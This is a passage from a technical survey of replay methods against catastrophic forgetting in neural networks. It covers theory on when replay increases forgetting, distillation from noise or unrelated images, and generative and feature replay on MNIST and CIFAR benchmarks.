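When reinforcement learning trains towards a target that already includes the old behaviour, however, replay doesn't change the best value of $\beta$, but it keeps the old outputs from disappearing from small batches by chance.

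### When real old examples make forgetting worse

In the linear example, the harmful input (0, 1) was artificial, and its target was the old model's prediction. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove that replaying real examples with correct targets can also do harm. They study linear regression without noise, in which one set of weights solves every task but no single task has enough examples to determine it. Training moves the weights to the nearest ones that fit, as in the linear example.

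Three inputs are enough to reproduce their worst case. Let $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and $b = (1, 1, 1)$ be old inputs with target 0, and let $c = (0, 1, 0)$ be the new input with target 1. The old weights are $(0, 0, 0)$, and the weights $(0, 1, -1)$ fit all three inputs.

- Without replay, training ends at $(0, 1, 0)$. The output for $a$ is still correct, and the output for $b$ is off by 1.
- When the trainer replays $b$, training ends at $(-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12)$. The output for $b$ is now correct, but the output for $a$ is off by a half.

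Replay has moved the error from $b$ to $a$. If $a$ appears in each of 20 earlier tasks and $b$ in only one, replay raises the average squared error per task from 0.05 to 0.25. With more tasks, the average without replay shrinks towards zero, while the average with replay stays at 0.25. The replayed example is real, but $a$, which makes up nearly all of the old data, is not replayed. Replaying $a$ and $b$ together would have removed the error on both.

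Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that replaying old examples can increase expected forgetting even when the examples are chosen at random. This happens for some pairs of tasks in a space with enough dimensions, even if the number of replayed examples is a fixed fraction of the number of dimensions. The examples come from the old task's distribution, but they cover only some of the directions in which the old inputs vary.

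The geometry explains how partial coverage can be worse than none. After the first task, the weights still have some error $e$ relative to the weights that solve both tasks. This error lies in a direction that the first task's examples can't detect. Training on the second task removes the part of $e$ that the new and replayed examples do detect. The part that remains can point in a slightly different direction, which affects the first task. In the proof, the first task leaves only one direction undetermined. If that direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the space of weight changes that the second round of training can't detect, then

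$$\text{forgetting} = |e|^2\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta = \tfrac14|e|^2\sin^2 2\theta$$

Forgetting is zero at 0 degrees, rises to about 3% of $|e|^2$ at 10 degrees, peaks at 25% at 45 degrees, and falls back to zero at 90 degrees. Every replayed example can widen the angle. If the angle starts small, a little replay increases forgetting by moving the angle towards 45 degrees, and it takes more replay to move it past that peak. If the angle already exceeds 45 degrees, more replay can only help. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove a general version of this last result, averaged over random solutions, for any two tasks whose smallest angle is above 45 degrees. Replay is also harmless when there would have been no forgetting without it.

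They found the same rise and fall when they trained a small nonlinear network on linear tasks built to produce it. They also tested MNIST digits with up to ten replayed images. When the network learned 0 and 1 first and then 6 and 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 and 6 first and then 1 and 7, replaying two images caused more forgetting than replaying none, and replay began to help at four. The researchers suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them is sensitive to which images are replayed. The harm was small and occurred with far fewer images than most replay buffers hold.

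Whether replay does harm also depends on how the tasks relate to each other. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, analyse linear tasks whose inputs all come from the same bell-curve distribution, with equal spread in every direction. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that if the tasks also share one solution, forgetting in the resulting formula falls with every added replay example. Replay does harm only when the tasks are arranged in a more particular way. Which real examples are replayed also matters in ordinary experiments. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that filling the buffer with examples the network had learned quickly, or with ones it had learned slowly, significantly changed how much it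 forgot.

Even replaying every old training example does not guarantee success. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse a network with one hidden layer whose units cube their inputs. Each example has one part that carries a signal about the label and another that is pure noise. The network learns a series of two-class tasks, always training on all the data so far. Ding and colleagues prove that it can classify fresh examples of an early task almost perfectly and later fall to near chance, if the noise outweighs the signal that all the tasks together provide for that early task. The network can fit the stored examples by memorising their noise, which does not help it classify fresh ones. Later tasks with similar signals can also improve performance on a task that the network learned badly. Learning the tasks with stronger signals first helps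 the network learn and retain the weaker ones.

These results require a very noisy setting with few examples, where the number of examples grows no faster than about a power of the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. Full replay uses the same data as joint training, so the failure comes from having too few examples for the amount of noise. A perfect generator could do better because it could supply fresh noise with every sample, but a generator trained on the same few examples may memorise their noise as well.

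### How much does a small buffer reveal about the old task?

Some theory asks how well the training loss predicts the loss on fresh data when replay uses a small random buffer. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, consider a buffer with $l$ examples from each of $k$ past tasks, together with $n$ examples from the current task. They bound the gap between training and test loss by

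$$\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{kl+n}\,I(W;\text{data})}$$

where $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss can vary and $I(W;\text{data})$ measures how much the final weights $W$ reveal about the particular training examples. The bound is tightest for a buffer with a single example. Wen and colleagues take this as support for replaying a few examples instead of all past data.

That conclusion does not follow, because the derivation treats the loss on the mixed training data as an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, and the trainer mixes one old example with 10,000 new ones. The old task has a weight of 1/10,001 in the training loss but 1/2 in the average over tasks. A network that ignores its training data, with a loss of 0 on the new task and 1 on the old, has a training loss of almost 0 and a test loss of 1/2. Its weights are independent of the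 data, so the formula gives a gap of zero, when the actual gap is almost 1/2. The bound is valid only for a test loss that gives the old tasks the same small weight, and forgetting would barely change that loss.

Several of the same researchers corrected the weighting a year later. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, average the loss within each task first, so that every task counts equally. With $T$ tasks, $m$ stored examples per past task and $n$ current examples, the effective sample size becomes

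$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(T-1)/m + 1/n}$$

Storing 100 images per digit, as van de Ven and colleagues did, gives $m = 200$ for each pair of digits. In the fifth task, with about 12,000 new images, the effective sample size is only about 50. Doubling the number of new images barely changes it, but doubling the number of stored images raises it to about 99.

The full bound adds two sources of error, and the trade-off between them depends on the layer at which one applies the bound. One comes from the limited sample size and from reusing the same examples. The other, which Gong and colleagues call drift, is the mismatch between the stored examples and the old task's true distribution. Drift is zero at the input layer, because randomly chosen stored images are an unbiased sample of the old images. It arises in later layers, where the network has fitted its features to those particular images.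 The theorem assumes that the buffer holds randomly chosen real examples. Generated images can be biased even at the input layer, for example when the generator draws too few slanted 1s.

This form of drift uses a ratio of densities, so it can become infinite when a finite buffer approximates a continuous distribution. Gong and colleagues therefore also give a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the mismatch at a layer by the largest factor by which the layers above could amplify it. In deep networks, this factor is many orders of magnitude too large to be useful.

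In a simulation with known true losses, the gap between training and test loss shrank roughly as $m^{-0.44}$ as the buffer grew, close to the predicted $m^{-0.5}$. The average gap per task also rose from 0.0045 with two tasks to 0.0156 with 16, which the effective sample size alone does not explain. The bounds therefore describe how the gap changes with buffer size better than they predict its actual value. They also apply only to this gap, which can be small even when the network has forgotten a task, as long as it does as badly on the stored examples as on the test data.

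### Does avoiding forgetting require perfect memory?

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what a learner would need to guarantee that it never forgets. For each task, they define the set of all weight settings that meet a chosen standard, such as an average loss below some threshold. An optimal learner must always choose weights that are in the sets of all tasks so far, whatever those tasks are.

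Suppose a thousand weight settings meet the standard on both of the first two tasks. The learner needs only one of them for now, but the third task may rule out all but one, and the learner can't know in advance which one that will be. It must therefore remember enough to recover every setting that is still acceptable, although it doesn't need to distinguish between settings that would perform equally well on every possible task. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory and prove, under mild technical conditions, that an optimal learner must have it.

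They also argue that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. One of their examples, a linear model that must keep its error on every example below a threshold, is doubtful. Each old example puts two linear limits on the weights, so if the learner has stored the examples, linear programming can efficiently find weights within all the limits. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, but even fitting a single task can be NP-hard for them, so the difficulty is not specific to continual learning.

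In noiseless linear regression with $d$ weights, a learner can remember old tasks perfectly without storing every example, by keeping its current weights and a description of the directions that the old inputs span. According to Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, this description takes on the order of $d^2$ numbers, about as much memory as $d$ examples, however many examples the learner has seen. This memory requirement also assumes that the learner must succeed on every possible sequence of tasks, and real sequences may be much easier.

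Knoblauch and colleagues regard replay as approximating perfect memory, because stored or generated examples stand in for the combined distribution of all past tasks. They expect replay to work when suitable weights are easy to find and the weights that do well on these examples are nearly the same as those that do well on every real task.

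## What happens when the replayed inputs are noise or belong to another task?

In principle, replay can work with inputs that never occurred in the old task, provided that training on them limits the weight changes that would alter the network's outputs on the old inputs. Experiments can test this by changing only the inputs and still using the old network to label them.

### Random patterns in a small network

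In *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal*, Robins (1995) trained a network with 32 input, 16 hidden and 32 output units on 20 random binary items, then on ten more. He averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

He first rehearsed real items on two schedules. In random rehearsal, he picked a few old items for each new one and trained the network on that fixed set. In sweep rehearsal, he kept the new item in every epoch (one pass through the training set) but redrew the old items each time. Sweep rehearsal preserved the old items much better. Training on a fixed set can settle the weights on values that suit those few old items but ruin the network's answers to the rest. Sweep rehearsal gives each old item little training, but if the network's answer to an item drifts, training on that item corrects the weights the next time it comes up.

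Robins then replaced the old items with pseudo-samples. He fed random binary inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and rehearsed from pools of 8, 32 or 128 such pairs. Sweep rehearsal of pseudo-samples protected the old items better than random rehearsal of the real items. In his account, learning a new item alone can change the network's function across all inputs, while rehearsing pseudo-samples alongside it keeps the change closer to that item.

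The old items in this experiment were themselves random binary patterns, so the pseudo-inputs came from nearly the same distribution. The result therefore does not show that noise is good enough in general. Two random 32-bit patterns differ in 16 places on average, whether both are old items or one is a pseudo-input. A pool of 128 random patterns will also almost certainly span all 32 input directions, which would determine a linear model's output for every input. The result is consistent with the coverage argument, but the experiment did not test inputs from a different distribution.

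### Noise in place of digits

Noise covers images of digits poorly. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image had a 50% chance of being lit, about 392 would be lit, give or take 14. A typical digit has only about 150 lit pixels, which form connected strokes.

Shin and colleagues used Gaussian noise to simulate a generator that has learned nothing about the old inputs. They first tested this on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way. The ten labels stay the same, but the images from different tasks have little in common. Replaying noise with the old solver's recorded responses did not reduce forgetting, while replaying generated images preserved almost all of the accuracy on the old tasks.

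They used the same conditions on the five pairs of digits to separate two things that replay might restore, the old outputs and the old inputs. Training without replay restores neither. By their account, noise with recorded responses restores only the outputs, while generated or real digits restore both. If the network forgot only because the old labels had disappeared from its training targets, noise should have helped, but it did not.

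The separation may not have been clean, because a classifier rarely spreads noise evenly over its classes. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) reports how trained networks labelled random images. A digit classifier labelled 29,280 of 60,000 noise images as 8 and 233 as 1. A classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 put 49,971 of 50,000 into a single class. If the solver in the replay experiment also labelled noise this unevenly, the noise did not restore the old outputs either. The experiment still shows that plain noise is a poor substitute for old digits, but not that a balanced set of old labels would be useless.

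### Labelling the new task's inputs

Learning without Forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, needs neither a generator nor a buffer. It runs the new task's inputs through the old network, records the outputs, and trains the new network to match them while it also learns the new labels. van de Ven and Tolias class this as replay in which the current task supplies the inputs. For each new input $x$, the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested adds the following term to the loss:

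$$-\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{old classes}} p^{T}_{\text{old}}(o\mid x)\,\log p^{T}_{\theta}(o\mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the old and new networks' probabilities, softened with a temperature $T$ of 2.

On the split digits, the method scored 99.60% in the task-incremental setting, almost the same as joint training. It scored 71.18% when classifying digits as even or odd, 11 points above plain sequential training. In the class-incremental setting it scored 21.89%, only two points above plain sequential training.

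In the task-incremental setting, each pair of digits has its own output units, so an image of a 2 can keep its old scores for 0 and 1 while the network learns to classify it as a 2. In the class-incremental setting, all ten digits share one set of probabilities, so keeping the old scores conflicts with learning the new label. If the old network gives an image of a 2 a probability of 0.9 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, and both losses have equal weight at temperature 1, the combined loss is lowest when the new network gives 0.5 for 2, 0.45 for 0 and 0.05 for 1. The new digit still ranks first, as it does for every other training image. The network is therefore never trained to rank an old digit clearly above a new one, which would require images of the old digits.

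The method did better on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which van de Ven and colleagues split into ten tasks. Its class-incremental accuracy was 25.57%, compared with 7.71% for plain sequential training and 49.78% for joint training. Standard generative replay reached only 9.67%, so replaying real images from another task can work better than replaying poorly generated images of the old ones. However, forgetting was easier to avoid in this comparison because the convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, which limited forgetting to the later layers.

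New inputs help when they make the network use the same features as the old ones. A photograph of a leopard contains fur, ears and legs, so training the network to keep its old output for that photograph also restricts the weights that recognise a tiger. In the linear theory, the two images have overlapping gradients. If the new images lack a feature that the old task used, training on them does not protect the network's use of that feature.

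Shin and colleagues tested this by changing only the inputs to Learning without Forgetting. Their network learned SVHN house numbers first and then MNIST handwritten digits. When the old responses were computed on handwritten digits, accuracy on house numbers fell once training began to change the shared weights. When they were computed on generated house numbers instead, the network kept most of that accuracy. Both versions learned the handwritten digits well. The white-on-black digits evidently did not exercise enough of what the network used to read coloured, cluttered photographs.

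### Adding photographs from elsewhere

Unlabelled photographs from an outside collection could fill some of the gaps. *Prior-Free Continual Learning with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Caltech256, which has 30,607 images of objects. They matched the old network's outputs on the new task's images, on the Caltech256 images, or on both. The results below are class-incremental accuracies. TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes.

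| Inputs for the old network's outputs | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62% | 17.27% | 8.62% | 7.92% |
| New task | 20.71% | 30.39% | 12.92% | 19.16% |
| Caltech256 | 25.93% | 20.72% | 11.52% | 7.91% |
| Both | 60.88% | 43.71% | 28.88% | 14.84% |
| Joint training | 92.20% | 70.21% | 70.21% | 59.99% |

The second row is essentially Learning without Forgetting. It gained one point on CIFAR-10 with two classes per task, four on CIFAR-100 with ten classes per task, and 11 to 13 in the two cases with 20 classes per task. Coverage would produce this pattern, because images from 20 classes show more kinds of object than images from two. The columns also differ in dataset and number of tasks, so variety may not be the only cause.

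Caltech256 on its own helped little, but on CIFAR-10 the combination gained 41 points. That put it slightly above ordinary replay of 500 stored images, which reached 57.74%. This is probably because the two kinds of image prevent different kinds of damage. Matching the old outputs on new images limits how far training pushes down the scores of the old classes, and the outside photographs protect features that the new images don't contain. Caltech256 also overlaps with CIFAR-10, since it includes aeroplanes, horses, dogs and frogs, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

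On TinyImageNet, using the outside images alone worked no better than using no protection against forgetting, and adding them to the new task's images lowered accuracy by more than four points. Zhuo and colleagues suspected that the problem came from images on which the old and new networks already agreed, so they kept only the half of each mixed batch with the largest disagreement. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.33%, but on TinyImageNet the final method reached 18.75%, about the same as with the new task's images alone.

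### When unrelated images are enough

Work on distillation appears to contradict the claim that replayed inputs must cover the old data. Distillation trains a student network to match a teacher network's outputs. If the old network is the teacher, distillation is replay without a new task. Nayak and colleagues trained students on images unrelated to the teacher's training data. They tested both the original image sets and "balanced" sets, in which the teacher assigned roughly equal numbers of images to each class. Augmentation here means adding rotated, flipped, rescaled or noisier copies of the images.

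| Images used for distillation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, unbalanced | 81.62% | 14.38% | 2.09% |
| Noise, balanced | 92.88% | 31.30% | 5.40% |
| House numbers and TinyImageNet, balanced | 98.75% | 64.90% | 45.23% |
| The same, with augmentation | 98.96% | 79.19% | 67.18% |
| The teacher's own training images | 99.25% | 81.78% | 69.65% |

A student can learn to read digits fairly well from noise alone, and nearly as well as usual from unrelated photographs. The few classes that TinyImageNet shares with CIFAR-10 do not explain the result, since a student trained on a mixture of house numbers and celebrity faces, with augmentation, still reached 75.87% on CIFAR-10.

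Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, went further and took all the inputs from one photograph. They cut it into many small pieces, then rotated, sheared and recoloured them. A student trained from scratch on these pieces reached 94.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.26% for a student that used the real training images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 73.80% and 78.06%. On ImageNet, a student trained on pieces of a city scene that contains hardly any of the 1,000 object classes reached 69.0%, just below its teacher's 69.5%.

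These students did not need inputs that matched the teacher's training data. Asano and Saeed also plotted the student's internal features in two dimensions, and the pieces of the photograph clustered in the middle with the real CIFAR-10 images around them. Such maps distort distances, but this one suggests that the student was extrapolating well beyond its training inputs. The claim that replayed inputs must cover the old input distribution is too strict if it means they must look like the old inputs or occur as often.

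### What made those inputs sufficient

The content of the images still mattered a great deal. With a smaller student, Asano and Saeed obtained 66.12% on CIFAR-100 from a photograph of animals, 57.87% from one of a bridge, 39.68% from a space telescope image and 19.50% from an image of pure noise. On ImageNet, the noise image gave 0.1%, which is chance, while the city scene gave 52.2% after the same amount of training. Images dense with detail generally did best, because they contain edges, corners and textures that also make up cats and lorries. Noise contains few of these. *Mosaicking to Distill* (2021) builds on a similar idea, that images from a very different domain may lack important patterns. It tries to supply those patterns by taking such images apart and reassembling them into ones closer to the original domain.

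The replayed inputs also have to cover all of the teacher's classes. Nayak and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher with about 10,000 real training images, drawn from two, four, six, eight or all ten classes. The student's accuracy on all ten classes was 19.56%, 34.50%, 46.08%, 58.94% and 71.24%, respectively. A student that learned nothing about the missing classes could have scored up to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in the first four cases, so these results give no sign that the actual students learned about classes they had not seen. In a separate comparison of noise, synthetic images and natural images, accuracy rose as the images came closer to the training data in the teacher's features, but with only three kinds of image, this is suggestive at best.

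Soft targets can make up for a missing class. One student in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* was distilled without any images of 3s, yet it misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 test images of 3s, and only 14 after the bias of the output unit for 3 was corrected. The student had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to 3 on images of other digits. But soft targets are not essential. When Asano and Saeed trained a student on only the teacher's top class, accuracy fell from 93.32% to 91.89% on CIFAR-10, from 68.69% to 60.75% on CIFAR-100, and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet. The extra detail in soft targets probably matters more when there are many similar classes.

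Variety helped even when it came from simple editing. Flipping and cropping pieces of the photograph gave 55.05% on CIFAR-100, and adding a step that pasted parts of one piece into another raised this to 68.69%. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, augmentation raised the CIFAR-10 result for balanced noise from 31.30% to 67.40%. Rescaling may have helped by turning single noisy pixels into larger patches, which look a little more like parts of real images.

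### Why noise can teach a student but not protect a solver

In "subliminal learning", a student picks up a teacher's abilities from seemingly irrelevant outputs. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave a network ten output units for digits and some extra "ghost" outputs with no task. They trained the teacher only on digits, so its ghost outputs changed only because they shared a hidden layer with the digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights then learned to match the ghost outputs on images of pure noise. It never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs, but it classified 75.16% of MNIST test images correctly. Students with different initial weights scored 9.52%, about chance. The students in these experiments had nothing else to learn, which could make a large difference.

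If two networks have similar weights, the difference between their outputs on an input is roughly linear in the difference between their weights. Reducing the output difference therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's in every direction that affects the output on that input. Noise varies in all its pixels, so its outputs depend on many of these directions, each of them weakly. Li and colleagues found that noise worked better than real digits here. That advantage probably does not extend to ordinary replay, which records the class outputs themselves. In the distillation table above, real digits gave 99.25% and balanced noise 92.88%. The need for shared initial weights may not be general either, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports such transfer between language models with different initial weights.

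In replay, the new solver often starts as an exact copy of the old one, so its weights are as close to the teacher's as possible. By this reasoning, replayed noise should keep pulling it back towards the old weights. The new task pulls the other way, and a simple model shows why the noise can lose. Let $d$ be how far one weight has moved from its old value. The new task's loss is $(d-1)^2$, so it is smallest at $d = 1$, and replay adds a penalty $s\,d^2$. Their sum is smallest at

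$$d = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

Suppose the outputs on real old inputs depend heavily on this weight, so that $s = 9$. The weight then moves only 10% of the way. If the outputs on noise barely depend on it, so that $s = 0.1$, the weight moves 91% of the way and most of the protection is gone. Without a new task, the best value is $d = 0$ for any positive $s$, however small. A student with nothing else to learn can therefore recover the old function from weak evidence if it trains for long enough.

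The results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation. Unrelated images brought a student close to its teacher when there was no new task, but in the continual-learning experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, accuracy was 25.93% with Caltech256 alone. The two experiments used different networks, images and training schedules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the new task.

Multiplying the noise replay loss by 90 would raise $s$ from 0.1 to 9 in the simple model. But it would also multiply the penalty on every other weight that the noise affects, including those that must change for the new task. Inputs close to the old data put most of the penalty on the weights used for the old task and leave the others freer to change.

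## How good must the generated samples be?

Generated samples lie between random noise and real old data. In their 2020 experiments on brain-inspired replay, van de Ven and colleagues tested how closely the samples must resemble the real data. Very poor images were enough for simple digits, but the same method failed on longer and more complex problems.

### Poor digits can protect a trained network

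After finding that replay still worked on the five pairs of digits with very few images, the researchers varied the quality of the images instead. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, normally with 400 units in each hidden layer, and they cut this to as few as 10. At that size, the ten numbers in the last hidden layer determined all 784 pixels of an image. The images were visibly poor, but accuracy fell only moderately.

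Poor images can be enough, as small amounts of replay can, because keeping knowledge takes less information than learning it again. A solver that keeps its old weights needs replay only to correct the answers that new training disturbs, and even a smudged 0 can reveal such a disturbance. When the researchers reset the networks before each new task, poor images no longer gave comparable accuracy. The solver then had to learn what distinguishes a 0 from a 6 using only the replayed images, and it couldn't learn details that the images left out.

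### Where poor samples stop working

The first harder test was permuted MNIST with 100 different pixel shuffles, where the solver had to name the digit without being told which shuffle applied. Standard generative replay beat synaptic intelligence, which protects important weights, for the first ten tasks, but its accuracy fell quickly after about 15. By the end, the generator would have needed to produce 1,000 kinds of image, ten digits in each of 100 pixel arrangements.

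A shortage of replayed images was probably not the main cause. Each step used 256, or fewer than three per old task by the hundredth task, but an improved version of the method later succeeded with the same number.

The second test split the CIFAR-100 photographs into ten tasks of ten classes. In the task-incremental setting, methods without a generator prevented almost all forgetting, but standard generative replay did worse than no protection. Van de Ven and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the generated images. Their loss weights may have made the problem worse, because replay carries nine tenths of the weight by the tenth task. The solver then trains mostly on unrecognisable images with unreliable labels from the previous solver.

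### Five repairs

A larger, better generator might have helped, but such generators need a lot of computation and are hard to train on one task after another. The researchers instead made five changes, four of them loosely modelled on the brain.

They first merged the generator and the solver by adding a classification layer on top of a variational autoencoder's encoder, which already turns an image into a compact description. The same network can then classify images with its encoder and generate them with its decoder. Its loss on new data is the sum of the classification loss and the autoencoder's loss.

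The second change lets the trainer choose which class to replay. A standard autoencoder draws its random numbers from one bell curve for all classes. The new version has a separate bell curve for each class and learns each curve's centre and spread in training. To replay a tiger, the network draws from the tiger curve. The solver still labels the result, so if the sample looks more like a leopard, its target can reflect that.

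Gating, the third change, switches off a different random subset of decoder units for each class (or each task, on permuted MNIST). Classes then share fewer decoder weights, which should reduce interference between them. The class to be generated is known during training, so the right units are easy to select. At test time the network uses only the encoder, which has no gates, so the class does not have to be known in advance.

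The fourth change replays internal features instead of images. On CIFAR-100, five convolutional layers reduce the 3,072 colour values of an image to 1,024 features. The decoder generates these features directly, and they enter the solver just above the convolutional layers, so the generator does not have to produce realistic images.

Finally, soft targets replaced hard ones, so a poor sample halfway between two classes no longer has to be labeled as only one of them.

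### Which repairs mattered, and what they cost

With all five changes, replay avoided most of the forgetting on CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting. The network for permuted MNIST had no convolutional layers, so replay ran there without feature replay. It beat synaptic intelligence after all 100 tasks, and combining the two methods raised accuracy further, to 0.904.

The best class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was 34.4%, and reaching it also required synaptic intelligence. The researchers knew of no better result without stored data, but joint training reached about 50% in their later comparison.

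They tested each change by adding it alone to standard replay and by removing it alone from the full method. Feature replay had the largest effect. No single change matched the full method on permuted MNIST or in the class-incremental setting, and removing any change except the merging of the two networks reduced accuracy. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, and class-conditional sampling and gating especially depended on the other changes. Merging the two networks mainly avoided the need to train a second one, although with synaptic intelligence it also raised the CIFAR-100 result from 0.334 to 0.344.

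Replayed features reach only the layers above the point where they enter, so they can't protect the layers below. If those lower layers change, a photograph of a tiger produces different features, and the generator's old tiger features no longer match it. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore trained the convolutional layers beforehand on CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of different classes, and then froze those layers. They did the same for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the result of 0.344 depends on having suitable features from the start. The researchers expect frozen layers to limit learning when new inputs look very different from the pretraining images.

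### Replaying features while the early layers still learn

Also in 2020, Liu, Wu and colleagues trained an adversarial network to generate the features just below the classification layer (*Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning*). Rather than freeze the early layers, they kept the rest of the solver trainable and penalized changes to the features it computes for the new task's images. The penalty has the same weakness as Learning without Forgetting, since the new images may not activate every feature that the old classes used.

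They also tested how the choice of layer affects the result. The solver learned CIFAR-100 in four tasks of 25 classes, and they measured its accuracy over all the classes so far:

| What the generator produces | After 2 tasks | After 3 tasks | After 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 37.7% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Features after block 1 | 41.6% | 26.5% | 20.1% |
| Features after block 2 | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
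| Features after block 3 | 51.1% | 37.0% | 26.6% |
| Features after block 4 | 57.6% | 48.2% | 41.5% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that high-level features are simpler to generate, and that replay lower in the network makes it harder to keep the classification layer from favouring the newest task. The penalty on feature changes moved with the replay layer, so the table does not isolate the effect of generation difficulty. Another of their results more directly supports the idea that high-level features are simpler to generate. They replaced the adversarial generator with a single bell curve for each class, defined by the mean and covariance of its features, and this did worse than the adversarial network but still performed well. A class is much easier to cover when its examples form one compact cluster.

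Their analysis also suggests why freezing early layers can work. When they trained a network on the four tasks without protection, its early features stayed fairly similar and its later ones changed most. In a network with good general features, replay may therefore mostly need to protect the later layers.

*Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a hybrid method that replays images but aims for the simpler target of matching features. The generator produces images, but the discriminator judges only the features that the solver extracts from them, so the images don't have to look realistic as long as they produce the right features. Because the images enter at the solver's first layer, every layer can keep learning.

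Generated features can also be poor. Khan, Cygert and colleagues (2023), in *Looking through the past*, found that the features from brain-inspired replay still lay far from real ones in the autoencoder's compressed description. They made three changes:

- A new loss term made the encoder give an original and its reconstruction the same description.
- Another term kept the new encoder's descriptions of replayed features close to the old encoder's.
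- Before replaying a generated feature, they passed it through the old encoder and decoder ten times, which moved it closer to real ones.

They trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes first and then added two classes at a time. Accuracy, averaged over all stages, rose from 44.95% to 53.75%, compared with 64.7% for joint training. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger photographs, it rose from 38.93% to 48.94%, compared with 64.2%. In a shorter sequence of six tasks, each of the three changes added between one and a little over two points. So better samples still helped after replay had moved to features. These results are not comparable with 0.344, because the frozen lower layers had learned from the first 50 classes, a better starting point than CIFAR-10.

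### Precision and recall

A generator can fail by producing samples unlike any real data, or by leaving out some of the real data. Precision measures the first failure and recall the second, which makes recall a measure of coverage. To compute them, van de Ven and colleagues passed 10,000 real test images and 10,000 generated samples through a separate classifier and grouped the resulting features into 20 clusters. Let $P(\omega)$ be the share of real features in cluster $\omega$ and $Q(\omega)$ the share of generated ones. For any positive number $\lambda$,

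$$\text{precision} = \sum_\omega \min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_\omega \min\big(P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)/\lambda\big)$$

Varying $\lambda$ traces a curve. Precision reaches the share of generated samples that fall in clusters with some real data at one end, and recall reaches the share of real data that falls in clusters with some generated samples at the other.

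These quantities correspond closely to the two earlier bounds on the old loss. One example is the generator that should draw 0s and 1s equally but draws a 1 only a tenth of the time, with each digit treated as one cluster. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall are both 0.6, which is 1 minus the total variation distance of 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.2$, recall reaches 1 and precision is 0.2, which is $1/C$ for the density ratio $C = 5$. If the generator never draws a 1, recall can't rise above 0.5 for any $\lambda$. Full recall therefore gives a finite bound on the old loss, at least at the level of clusters, and higher precision at full recall tightens the bound.

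The five repairs improved precision and recall by similar amounts, and Khan and colleagues' changes also improved both, so we can't tell from either result whether the gain in precision or the gain in recall reduced forgetting. Twenty clusters are also too few to separate 100 classes. A generator could stop producing beavers and still have full recall if otters filled the same cluster.

*Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning* (2018), which studies generators alone, separates the two better. Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues taught generators the ten MNIST digits one at a time. They measured how often a trained classifier recognised the requested digit in a sample, as Wu and colleagues had done for their replay generators. They also trained a new classifier on generated samples and tested it on real digits.

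When a conditional adversarial generator was trained with ten stored images of each old digit instead of generative replay, 95.72% of its samples passed the recognition check. Classifiers trained on such samples averaged only 66.14% accuracy on real digits, with large differences between runs. With generative replay, 99.26% of samples passed and classifiers averaged 93.89%. Lesort and colleagues attribute the stored-image result to overfitting. A generator that copies a few stored digits can produce recognisable images that vary too little to train a classifier well.

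That test required a new classifier to learn everything from the samples, so it resembles the reset experiment more than ordinary replay. The experiment with the ten-unit autoencoder used ordinary replay, and very poor images did only moderate harm. But the researchers did not report precision and recall for those images, so it is unclear whether coverage fell too. The evidence links forgetting more firmly to missing variety than to poor appearance, but none of these experiments changed one while holding the other fixed.

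Shen and colleagues found that detection of faked faces improved as they replayed more samples, which they attribute to broader coverage. But replaying more samples also makes the estimate of the old loss less noisy, so this result does not settle the question either.

### Adversarial networks or autoencoders?

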